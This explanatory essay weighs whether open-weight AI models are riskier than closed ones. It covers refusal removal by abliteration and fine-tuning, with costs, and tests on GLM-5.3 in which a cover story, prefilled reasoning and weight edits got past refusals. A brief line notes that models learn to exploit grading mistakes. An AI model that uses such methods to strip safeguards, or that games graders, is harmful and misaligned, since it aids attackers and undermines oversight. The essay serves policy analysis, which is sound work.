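# Are open-weight AI models riskier than closed ones? The argument from free modification and lost control

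## The argument and the terms it uses

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and change, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service it controls. Developers, researchers and governments have disagreed since at least 2019 about whether publishing a capable model is riskier than keeping it closed. The common argument that it is riskier is roughly that anyone who has the weights can alter the model just as its developer can, and the developer can no longer see what people do with it, block them or take the model back.

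### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, given by a number called a weight. Together, the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output.

An algorithm, not a person, sets a model's weights. During training, it runs examples through the network and adjusts the connections when the output is wrong, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert survey that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

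Fine-tuning is further training, after pre-training, on a smaller set of examples to change the model's behaviour or skills. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes. Developers use the same technique for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Fine-tuning typically changes the same numbers that pre-training set, rather than adding a separate part to the model, so anyone who has the weights and some examples can change those numbers again. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied open weights for the White House in 2024. According to the *Background* chapter of its report, customising a model typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training one.

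Refusal training is one of a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. Other safeguards are separate from the weights. A chatbot combines a model with other software, which may include filters that check inputs and outputs, and the company may monitor accounts for signs of misuse. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without these filters or monitoring. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that deleting a single line of code removed the safety filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

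### From closed to open

Developers can release a model in several ways that fall between keeping it inside the laboratory and letting anybody copy it. Solaiman (2023) ordered these on a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. The table below follows a version of that scale that Bengio and colleagues use, with some of their examples.

| Kind of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
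|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted chat or app | Type requests into the developer's own interface | Midjourney v7 |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Supply examples for further training under the developer's eye | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Download of the weights | Run, copy and change the model on any suitable computer | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
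| Download of weights, data and code | Study and repeat the training as well | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The distinction that matters for risk is between fine-tuning a model through a service and downloading its weights. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that as long as the model stays on the developer's machines, the developer can update filters, monitor usage, revoke a customer's access or shut the model down entirely. The developer can also offer trusted access, which limits the riskiest functions to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. None of these controls work on a copy on somebody else's computer.

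People often call downloadable models "open source", but the term fits them badly. In software, the source is the text that programmers write, and an open-source licence lets anyone use and alter it for any purpose. An AI model instead has weights, code that runs it, code that trained it, and training data, and a developer can publish any of these without the others. Most publish the weights and keep the data and the training code. Their licences may also carry conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade using the model's outputs to train other language models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, would reserve the term "open source" for models whose licences meet the ten criteria for open-source software. The licence hardly matters for an argument about misuse, though, because terms of use will not stop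 someone who is planning an attack. Competent programmers can also write the code to run a model themselves if the developer doesn't publish it.

Someone who has the weights may still lack the hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum cost of on-premises hardware for DeepSeek v3, a large model, at about $256,000, excluding servers. Renting machines avoids that outlay. Small models trained on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, can run on a personal computer but are somewhat less capable.

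### Five premises

Written out, the argument has more parts than its short form suggests.

1. People who hold the weights can change the model as freely as its developer can.
2. The developer can no longer monitor or moderate their use of the model, or revoke their access to it.
3. Developers of closed models have these controls, and the controls work.
4. Lack of such a model holds back some people who want to cause serious harm.
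5. What defenders gain from the release does not cancel the harm.

The conclusion is that releasing the weights is riskier than keeping them closed. A rough inequality shows how it depends on all five. Let N be the number of people who would cause serious harm with an unguarded model of this ability and could not do so without one, and let H be the average harm each would do. Let c be the share of them whom the controls on a closed model would stop, and o the share whom the safeguards left on an open one would stop. Let D be the harm that defenders prevent only because the weights are public. Release then raises the expected harm if

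N × (c − o) × H > D.

Premises (1) and (2) only bring o close to zero. If (1) were false, refusals would keep stopping people in every downloaded copy. If (2) were false, the developer could cut off misuse after the fact. But even if both are true, release changes little if closed services let so much misuse through that c is near zero as well. Release also changes little if everyone capable of the harm already has the means, because N is then zero, and a large enough D reverses the argument's conclusion. Without the other three premises, (1) and (2) establish only that the developer has lost control, which is also true of many models that nobody has reason to fear. For example, OpenAI cannot recall GPT-2, a text generator from 2019 that anyone may alter, but the model is weak by present standards.

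The inequality is a simplification, since altered models might do more harm than the originals and nobody has good figures for all the quantities in it. It is useful for showing where people disagree. Each premise is also a matter of degree, and people word some loosely in ordinary debate.

The phrase "as freely as its developer", for instance, covers two different abilities. One is refusal removal, which means changing the weights so that the model no longer declines requests (one family of such changes is called "abliteration"). The other is teaching the model dangerous skills it lacked. Seger and colleagues thought teaching new skills was harder than removing a filter, because it takes a suitable set of examples, computing power and expertise. Refusal removal is only as hard as the model's tamper resistance makes it. Tamper resistance is how much further training or editing a safeguard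 inside the weights can survive.

Premise (3) tends to get the least scrutiny. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) wrote in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that closed developers can "in theory" restrict or block access for malicious users. The qualifier "in theory" matters because users can sometimes get around a closed model's safeguards. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, needs no access to the weights. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service have sometimes weakened its refusals too. Anyone who compares an open model stripped of its safeguards with a closed model whose safeguards are intact therefore assumes premise (3) without testing it.

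### How the argument took shape

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but did not publish it. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such models to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It first released a much smaller version, then a larger one in May, when it also shared the two biggest with selected partners, and finally the full model in November. This became the standard example of staged release.

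Much of the present argument did not apply to that decision. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, so there were no refusals to remove, and the company offered the public no closed service to compare with a download. But premise (4) was already in doubt. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that other researchers could reproduce the work, and by August 2019 some had, for about $50,000 of rented computing. OpenAI could hope only to gain time by waiting. The same reasoning now applies to capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it.

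Later attempts at partial release ran into a different problem, which was that the weights leaked. In 2022, Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and the weights were on the public internet within about a week.

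Seger and colleagues gave the argument its classic form in September of that year. They argued that open release is worse than access through a service for three reasons: outsiders can get round any safeguard, they can fine-tune the model for harm without being monitored, and the release cannot be undone if harm appears. They also addressed premise (5). They granted that openness had, on balance, helped the defenders of ordinary software, but they expected capable AI to be different. Flaws in a model take long to research and are seldom easy to fix, and a developer who does find a fix cannot make downstream users install it. They thought the models of the day were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. They concluded that "some" highly capable future models should not be openly released, "at least not initially", which is a narrower claim than the slogans people later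 drew from it.

Kapoor and colleagues in effect replied to this argument in February 2024. They listed five properties that distinguish open models: broader access, greater customisability, the ability to adapt and run the model locally, the developer's inability to rescind access, and its inability to monitor or moderate use. Premises (1) and (2) nearly restate this list, but the paper derives the benefits of openness from the same properties. A hospital can run a local model without sending patient data to anyone, and scientists can keep using a version that a company would have retired. The paper also reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that past studies mostly had not assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues did not dispute (1) and (2), but they found the step from there to a net increase in harm unsupported.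 The US government took a similar position that July, when NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting the wide availability of weights at that time.

By 2026 the models had changed much more than the argument. Bengio and colleagues restate it by saying that the safeguards of open-weight models are easier to remove, their use is harder to monitor, and their release is irreversible. They add that the leading open models were by then less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such models "can be modified arbitrarily, used without oversight, and spread irreversibly". They illustrate this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and apt to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version.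 It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. The example is good evidence that closed developers can withdraw a faulty model. It is weaker evidence for premise (3) as a whole, because withdrawing a faulty model is easier than identifying a malicious customer who is trying to hide.

The best-known recent statement of the argument comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who also co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement. He published it on Anthropic's website in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and after an industry letter defending open weights. He wrote that open-weight models "do potentially present a higher risk than closed models", because guardrails are very difficult to apply to them, their use is very difficult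 to monitor, and nobody can withdraw the weights. He also doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He worried that, especially in biology, an attacker with a capable model might move quickly while a defence would take years.

Yet Amodei opposes a ban. He wrote that Anthropic has never advocated one and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He objected that the proposal then under discussion would restrict legitimate American businesses, which are not the people likely to misuse a model. In the terms used above, almost everyone it restricted would be outside N. He asked instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thought that testing should settle whether open models carry extra risk. Anthropic has a commercial interest here because it sells access to closed models. Amodei conceded that a ban would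 shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this was ever the aim. Whatever his motive, his position is consistent, because a higher risk from open weights is a reason to look for a remedy but doesn't show that any particular restriction would be one.

### The same model, or one more model

"Riskier than closed" can refer to two comparisons, and much of the dispute comes from confusing them. The first is between the harm that would follow if a developer published a model's weights and the harm that would follow if it offered the same model only as a service. The second is between the world as it is, with many weights already in circulation, and the same world with one more open release. NTIA made each comparison a separate condition in its analysis, counting a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones and also went beyond what weights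 already in wide circulation make possible.

The answers can differ sharply. Suppose a company is about to publish a model no better than one anybody can already download. Publishing it looks riskier than running the same model as a well-guarded service, but it adds very little risk to the world as it stands, because those who wanted such a model have one. Now suppose another company has built a model with a new level of skill, and its service would be so poorly guarded that most attackers would get through. Publishing the weights is then not much worse than running the service, though either would be a good deal worse than not offering the model at all.

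Two people can therefore disagree about a release without contradicting each other, if one compares it with a well-guarded service and the other with the models already out. Both comparisons matter. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another, and Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. Releases also affect the safety of closed models. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models to find a string of characters that makes a model comply when appended to a harmful request, and the same method worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

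## How easily a model's safeguards can be removed

Premise (1) is best supported for refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights can make it stop refusing requests, usually for far less than the cost of the computer that runs it, and can then give the modified model away. This is possible because of how developers build refusals into a model.

### Why refusals come off

A model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training. Refusal training comes later and is tiny by comparison. It changes how the model responds to certain kinds of request, but it doesn't delete what the model learned about the subject. Refusal training relies on the same knowledge it is meant to keep from users, because a model has to understand a request fairly well to recognise it as harmful.

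Refusal also seems to depend on a fairly small part of the network. Abliteration searches for the internal patterns that make a model refuse and alters the weights to weaken them, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Fine-tuning also weakens refusal, by training the model further on examples in which it complies. Both methods make only a small change to the model and leave its other skills mostly intact.

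If refusals had turned out to be closely tied to a model's other abilities, removing them would have damaged the model, which would have given open weights some protection against tampering. So we need to know both how far refusals fell in the experiments and how much skill the models lost.

Filters are a simpler case because they are separate from the weights, so anyone running the model on their own computer can leave them out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes this point about Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, which can guard its own hosted service but not a copy on someone else's hardware. Local users can add their own filters, and the French developer Mistral has published a small model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital might well install it, but someone planning an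 attack would not.

### What removal has cost since 2023

Meta used extensive adversarial testing and training on human feedback to make Llama 2-Chat safe before releasing it in 2023. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, undid the safety training for less than $200 on a single GPU, the kind of chip used to train and run most AI models. They fine-tuned versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Afterwards, the largest version refused about 1% of the requests in two sets of harmful prompts and kept its scores on two tests of general ability.

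The same month, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that small sets of examples could undo the safety training of both Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. More surprisingly, fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data also weakened the models' refusals, though less. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own paperwork may therefore unintentionally weaken its safeguards, and if the firm publishes that model, other people get the weakened version too.

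GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service, so this part of the evidence doesn't clearly separate open models from closed ones. The difference is that OpenAI could inspect the examples customers sent in or stop offering the service, while Meta could do neither with Llama 2.

The cost of removing safety training then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) puts the computing needed at hundreds of GPU hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard methods, removing it from the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 took five minutes and cost less than 50 cents, while the 70-billion version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the time to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. The smaller model's safety training could also be removed in half an hour using free computing time from Google.

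Hardly any of this required research into removing refusals. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, trace how fine-tuning in general was getting cheaper. When the inventors of one method applied it to GPT-3, it cut the number of values that had to be trained by a factor of about 10,000 and appeared to work about as well as training all of them. Combining it with less precise arithmetic cut the memory needed 15-fold. Researchers wanted these savings so that small laboratories could afford to adapt large models, for instance to minority languages. The same savings help someone who trains a model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, and it is hard to see how the methods could have helped the laboratories without also helping that person.

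The biggest change after 2024 was that removing safeguards took less skill. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a freely available program and no specialist hardware. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times reprint of the account, reports that the altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to discuss. The program's author told the Financial Times he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called abliteration, the technique for removing refusals, "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said that it evaluates its models rigorously before launch.

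### The case of GLM-5.3

Most of the models in these experiments could not have given an attacker much help. GLM-5.3 is a more serious case, because it can build working software exploits about as often as a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime.

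Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic then tested the published model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), they concluded that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". The model did refuse a direct malicious request, and it refused more than 90% of the requests in standard collections of plainly harmful ones. But there were several ways around these refusals. The researchers tried three of them in a simulated world, 50 times each, according to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*.

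| What the testers did | What an attacker would need | How often GLM-5.3 took part |
|---|---|---|
| Asked outright | Any access to the model | It refused |
| Presented the attack as an authorised exercise | Any access to the model | 64% |
| Wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it | Control over how the model runs | 92% |
| Altered the weights | The weights | 100% |

Only the methods in the last two rows depend on the model being open. Anyone can try a cover story on a closed model, since it is only text. Anthropic's testers tried one on Claude, which refused, although jailbreaks do work on some other closed models. Neither of the other two methods was possible on Claude, because its interface doesn't let customers write its reasoning for it and they have no access to its weights.

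With only 50 attempts per method, the figures are imprecise. The gap between 92% and 100% is four attempts, and a model that never refused in 50 attempts might still have a true refusal rate of up to about 6%. On this test, altering the weights did only slightly better than a trick that leaves them unchanged. Altering the weights has the practical advantage of being permanent. Nobody has to repeat the trick with each request, and a file with altered weights can be passed to people who wouldn't know how to perform it.

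Anthropic's alteration took about 2,200 GPU hours, or $4,400 at $2 an hour. *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, from the Japanese technology publisher ITmedia, gives the fullest breakdown of the results. The altered model refused about 3% of the requests in JailbreakBench, about 2% in HarmBench and 12% in StrongREJECT, which are standard collections of harmful requests. It did as well as the original on a test of scientific ability, and lost only a few per cent on some of the cyber tests. The results were much like those for Llama 2 three years earlier, when nearly all refusals also disappeared with little loss of skill.

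Other accounts give figures that look different but are mostly consistent with these. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives a refusal rate of 6%, the average of the three results, and 14% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version. The accounts conflict only on the 2,200 GPU hours, which Tom's Hardware attributes to Flash, while Vonk and ITmedia attribute them to GLM-5.3 itself. If Tom's Hardware is right, the full model presumably took more GPU hours.

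The $4,400 spent on GLM-5.3 is far more than the $2.50 that was enough for Llama 3, partly because GLM-5.3 is a much bigger model. The researchers' inexperience probably raised the cost too, since they had not used the method before, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*, a Turkish report. Vonk cites a footnote in which Anthropic estimates that a practised team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. Either sum is tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading system.

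Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so Vonk is right to warn against treating the company's report as a neutral verdict on open weights. But the central finding doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) notes that several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. The phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is more debatable. A model that refuses nine in ten harmful requests somewhat hinders a casual user who asks bluntly and gives up, but it barely hinders someone prepared to edit the weights, and two more weeks of hardening didn't visibly change that.

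### One alteration, many copies

The price of an alteration matters less than it might seem, because only one person has to pay it. Let C be the cost of altering a model once, n the number of people who end up using the altered copy, and r what each of them spends on obtaining and running it. The cost per user is then

C/n + r.

If C, the cost of removing the refusals, is $4,400, a lone user pays all of it. Spread over 100 users, it is $44 each, and over 10,000 users it is 44 cents each. The other term, r, is the same as for the unaltered model. As the copies spread, the refusals therefore add almost nothing to each user's cost of misuse.

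Besides attackers, the people who remove a model's safeguards may include hobbyists who dislike being refused, researchers, and companies with something to sell. To keep altered copies out of circulation, a developer would have to make removal too expensive for all of them, including those who do it for fun.

*Badllama 3* describes an add-on file of less than 100 megabytes that removes the refusals from any copy of Llama 3 as soon as a user attaches it. People who want an unguarded model can download the weights from the official source and get only the add-on from somewhere else.

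Altered models are now plentiful. Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in late May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report published by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The developer of the program that the Financial Times tried said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release the year before, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. If the developer's figures are right, each model was downloaded about 3,700 times on average. Even if each alteration had cost as much as Anthropic's, which is very unlikely for the small models that most people run, that would be about $1.20 per download.

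These counts are good evidence of how many altered models are available, but not of how often people misuse them. One release can lead to dozens of altered versions, one person may download several of them, and many users have lawful purposes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that unguarded models help with catching criminals and with security research. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research consortium NCITE, said that police may use them to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Some people on the social network X said they used theirs for pornography. NPR also reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. No one knows how many of the 13 million downloads were for each of these uses, because the models run on private machines where the developers can't see them.

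The remaining cost, r, is that of running the model, and it is substantial for the biggest models. Tom's Hardware estimates that GLM-5.3 needs 306 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone and runs at a workable speed on eight high-end chips, which together rent for about $30 an hour. At 100 tokens a second (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word), producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. Tom's Hardware suggests that this expense, rather than the model's refusals, may be the biggest obstacle for a malicious user.

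That is a fair point about one person renting a whole cluster to generate a single stream of text, but it is weaker against a business that splits the rent among many customers using the same machines. By September 2026, according to Fame Systems, one such start-up had abliterated GLM-5.3 and was selling access to it through an API, advertising offensive cyber operations among its uses. Its customers need no hardware of their own, but they again depend on a supplier that could in principle watch what they do and cut them off. This route therefore restores some of the control lost when the weights are downloaded.

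Smaller models need no such arrangement, and Schwartz told NPR that a $400 laptop is now enough. Chan and colleagues picture would-be attackers ranked by how much they stand to gain from an attack after subtracting its costs, so any fall in costs leads a few more of them to act. A group that can pay for a cluster to run GLM-5.3 would not have been deterred by another $4,400, so the spread of ready-made copies probably most affects people with a laptop and no training. They were held back by not knowing how to alter a model and no longer need to know, though the model they get is much weaker.

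### Models with few refusals to remove

Some open models refuse so few harmful requests that their safeguards hardly need removing. In tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it, The Next Web reported. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, refused none of 13 offensive cyber scenarios when the security company Irregular tested it unaltered, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

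That seems hard to reconcile with the 90% that Anthropic measured on the same model. The most likely explanation is that the requests differed. Collections such as HarmBench consist largely of requests that sound harmful. A hacking task in a test environment looks much like a security professional's daily work, and a developer that wants security professionals as customers has reason to allow it. GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model blocked sensitive biology questions, though fewer of them than American models did. A refusal rate therefore depends on the questions asked, and a model that refuses more than 90% of one set may not do so on another.

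For the tasks that SaferAI and Irregular chose, the share of would-be attackers whom an open model's remaining safeguards would stop (o) was about zero from the day of release, so removing refusals can't make it any worse. Counts of altered models also understate how many unguarded models are available, since some never had to be altered.

Closed models can also be weak at refusing harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reproduced results from a Stanford safety benchmark in November 2025, with scores from 0 to 1 where higher is safer. On the HarmBench part, the open-weight DeepSeek R1 scored 0.47 and Llama 4 Maverick 0.66. Among closed models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65, xAI's Grok-4 0.40 and OpenAI's GPT-5 0.98. Developers have since replaced these models, but the spread suggests that how well a model refuses as shipped depends more on its developer's effort than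 on whether the weights are public. If the weights are public, however, users can later remove the safeguards.

Removing refusals doesn't add to what a model can do. It gives access to knowledge and skills from pre-training and later training, and usually weakens them slightly. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's requests, yet it failed every task in an Anthropic exploit test on which GLM-5.3 scored 4%. A model that complies but can't do the task is not much use to an attacker. It may even do them some harm, because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, and a novice can't always tell them apart.

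The danger of removing a model's safeguards depends on what the model can do without them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) judge current safeguards trivial to subvert and present software for evaluating the dangerous capabilities underneath. Removing the refusals from a weak model exposes little that a search engine wouldn't. The same few hours of work expose much more if the model can find unknown flaws in a browser, and the procedure gets no harder as models improve, apart from the cost of a larger machine. Removing refusals unlocks less if the developer has kept dangerous material out of the training data, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss.

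## Whether attackers can build on a model as freely as its developers

Premise (1) covers more than removing refusals. If outsiders could change a model as freely as its developer can, they could also teach it new skills, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack. The danger of releasing a model would then depend both on what it can already do and on what others might train it to do.

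No technical barrier stops anyone with a model's weights from changing any number in the file, so in that sense an attacker is as free as the developer. But training such a large model also takes computers, data, skilled staff, tasks for the model to practise on, and suitable code. The developer already has all of these, while an outsider who downloads the model still has to find them.

### What a download leaves out

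A download normally contains the weights, a description of how the network fits together and the vocabulary that turns text into numbers. That is enough to run the model and continue training it. Developers usually withhold the training data and training code. For Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA says that the amount of training data and the methods used to collect and label it are undisclosed.

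These gaps matter less to someone who wants to extend a model than to someone who wants to repeat its training. The weights already reflect the pre-training data, so an outsider who wants to add a skill needs examples of that skill, not trillions more words of general text. Training code is also sometimes available. Z.ai has published slime, the software it uses for reinforcement learning, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score.) But such software is of little use without tasks to run in it, and Z.ai has not disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3.

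### The computers

To run at a reasonable speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs that run it. The memory needed is

number of weights × bytes per weight.

A model with 700 billion weights takes up 700 GB at one byte per weight. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used GPU, has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs nine of them. Storing each weight in half a byte halves the memory needed but loses some precision. Stored this way, a model with 2.8 trillion weights needs 1,400 GB, or eighteen GPUs.

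The actual models are somewhat bigger than these round figures. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives GLM-5.3's base model 700 billion weights, and Z.ai's headline figure for the family is 744 billion. SemiAnalysis counts 753,329,940,480 in the published files, enough to need ten GPUs. Reports also differ because of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion weights according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The 306 gigabytes that Tom's Hardware gave for GLM-5.3 would suit Flash at about a byte per weight, but it is far too little for the full model unless each weight is compressed to about three bits.

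Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* confirms the 2.8 trillion weights and the half-byte format. But Willison (2026), a software developer, noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download is 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot stores some parts of the model at higher precision. Holding a model of that size in memory takes twenty GPUs.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights alone | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
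| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | About 60 GB at half a byte each | 1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 320 GB at one byte each | 4, with nothing to spare |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 753 GB at one byte each | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB as published | 20 |

In practice the numbers are higher, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and these GPUs usually come in servers of eight. GLM-5.3 would therefore take two servers. The smallest documented set-up for K3 on H100s is four servers, or 32 GPUs, according to the hosting company Spheron. Newer GPUs have more memory, so fewer are needed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight NVIDIA B300s or eight AMD MI355Xs, which fit in one server. Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs for a production service, according to Northflank, another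 hosting company, but an attacker wouldn't need to serve thousands of customers.

Both models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, about 40 billion in GLM-5.3 and 104 billion in K3. This makes them faster than their size suggests, but the GPUs still have to hold all the weights because the next token may require different ones.

Renting is the obvious option. Sixteen GPUs cost $32 an hour, or about $23,000 for a month of continuous use, at the $2 per GPU-hour that Anthropic assumed when it altered GLM-5.3. They cost $60 an hour, or about $43,000 a month, at the price Tom's Hardware gave for a cluster of eight, about $3.75 per GPU-hour. Most individuals couldn't afford that for long, though a successful ransomware gang could.

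People who only want to use the model can pay a hosting provider instead of renting GPUs. Willison counted seven providers offering K3 when its weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, so 100 million would cost $440. Tom's Hardware estimates that generating the same number on a rented cluster would cost $8,422. But a host can see what its customers do and cut them off.

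Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common way of updating every weight needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight itself, two for the direction in which to change it, four for a more precise copy and eight for two running averages. For GLM-5.3, that is about 12,000 GB, or 151 GPUs. The cheap fine-tuning methods described earlier avoid most of that by training far fewer values, and they are enough to remove refusals.

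An attacker can also pick a smaller model. Gpt-oss-120b fits on a single GPU, and a model with 8 billion weights at half a byte each needs about 4 GB of memory, which a laptop has. Smaller models are less skilled, but the gap shrinks each year. GLM-5.3 has little more than a quarter of K3's weights but scored the same on a broad index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The article *GLM-5.3*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, argues that models with strong cyber skills are getting smaller, and so easier to modify and run.

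### What Z.ai added to GLM-5.2

GLM-5.3 is the best evidence of how much a capable team can add to a finished model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning all training after pre-training. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code and trigger them, GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, another test of attack-building, GLM-5.2 completed 39 of 869 tasks within six hours and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

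Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had the base for a model more than twice as good at building exploits. Even a thorough test of GLM-5.2 on its release date would have measured only what the model could do then, not what it could do after more training.

Z.ai's training process shows what an outsider would need. The company trained its model on more tasks, and more varied ones, than before. In one, the model received a machine-learning engineer's working environment and had to find out why a training system had slowed down, speed it up and prove that the results were no worse. Z.ai's developers couldn't build enough of these environments themselves, so they had AI agents build more. According to *GLM 5.3*, an explainer by the hosting company Baseten, one agent confirmed that each task was solvable. Z.ai then used an automatic grader, built without access to the reference solution,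 only if it rewarded a correct solution and gave nothing to attempts that did nothing or were unfinished. Without such checks, a model learns to exploit mistakes in the grading instead of learning the task.

Accounts differ on how far Z.ai meant to teach the model hacking skills. Axios reported that the company specifically let the model practise cyber tasks to improve at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai calls the cyber capability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reconciles the two accounts by saying that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that the model's skill at exploiting them then grew well beyond what the company had intended. If that is right, a company with no interest in attacks could produce the same result while training a model to write better software.

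### Who else could do it

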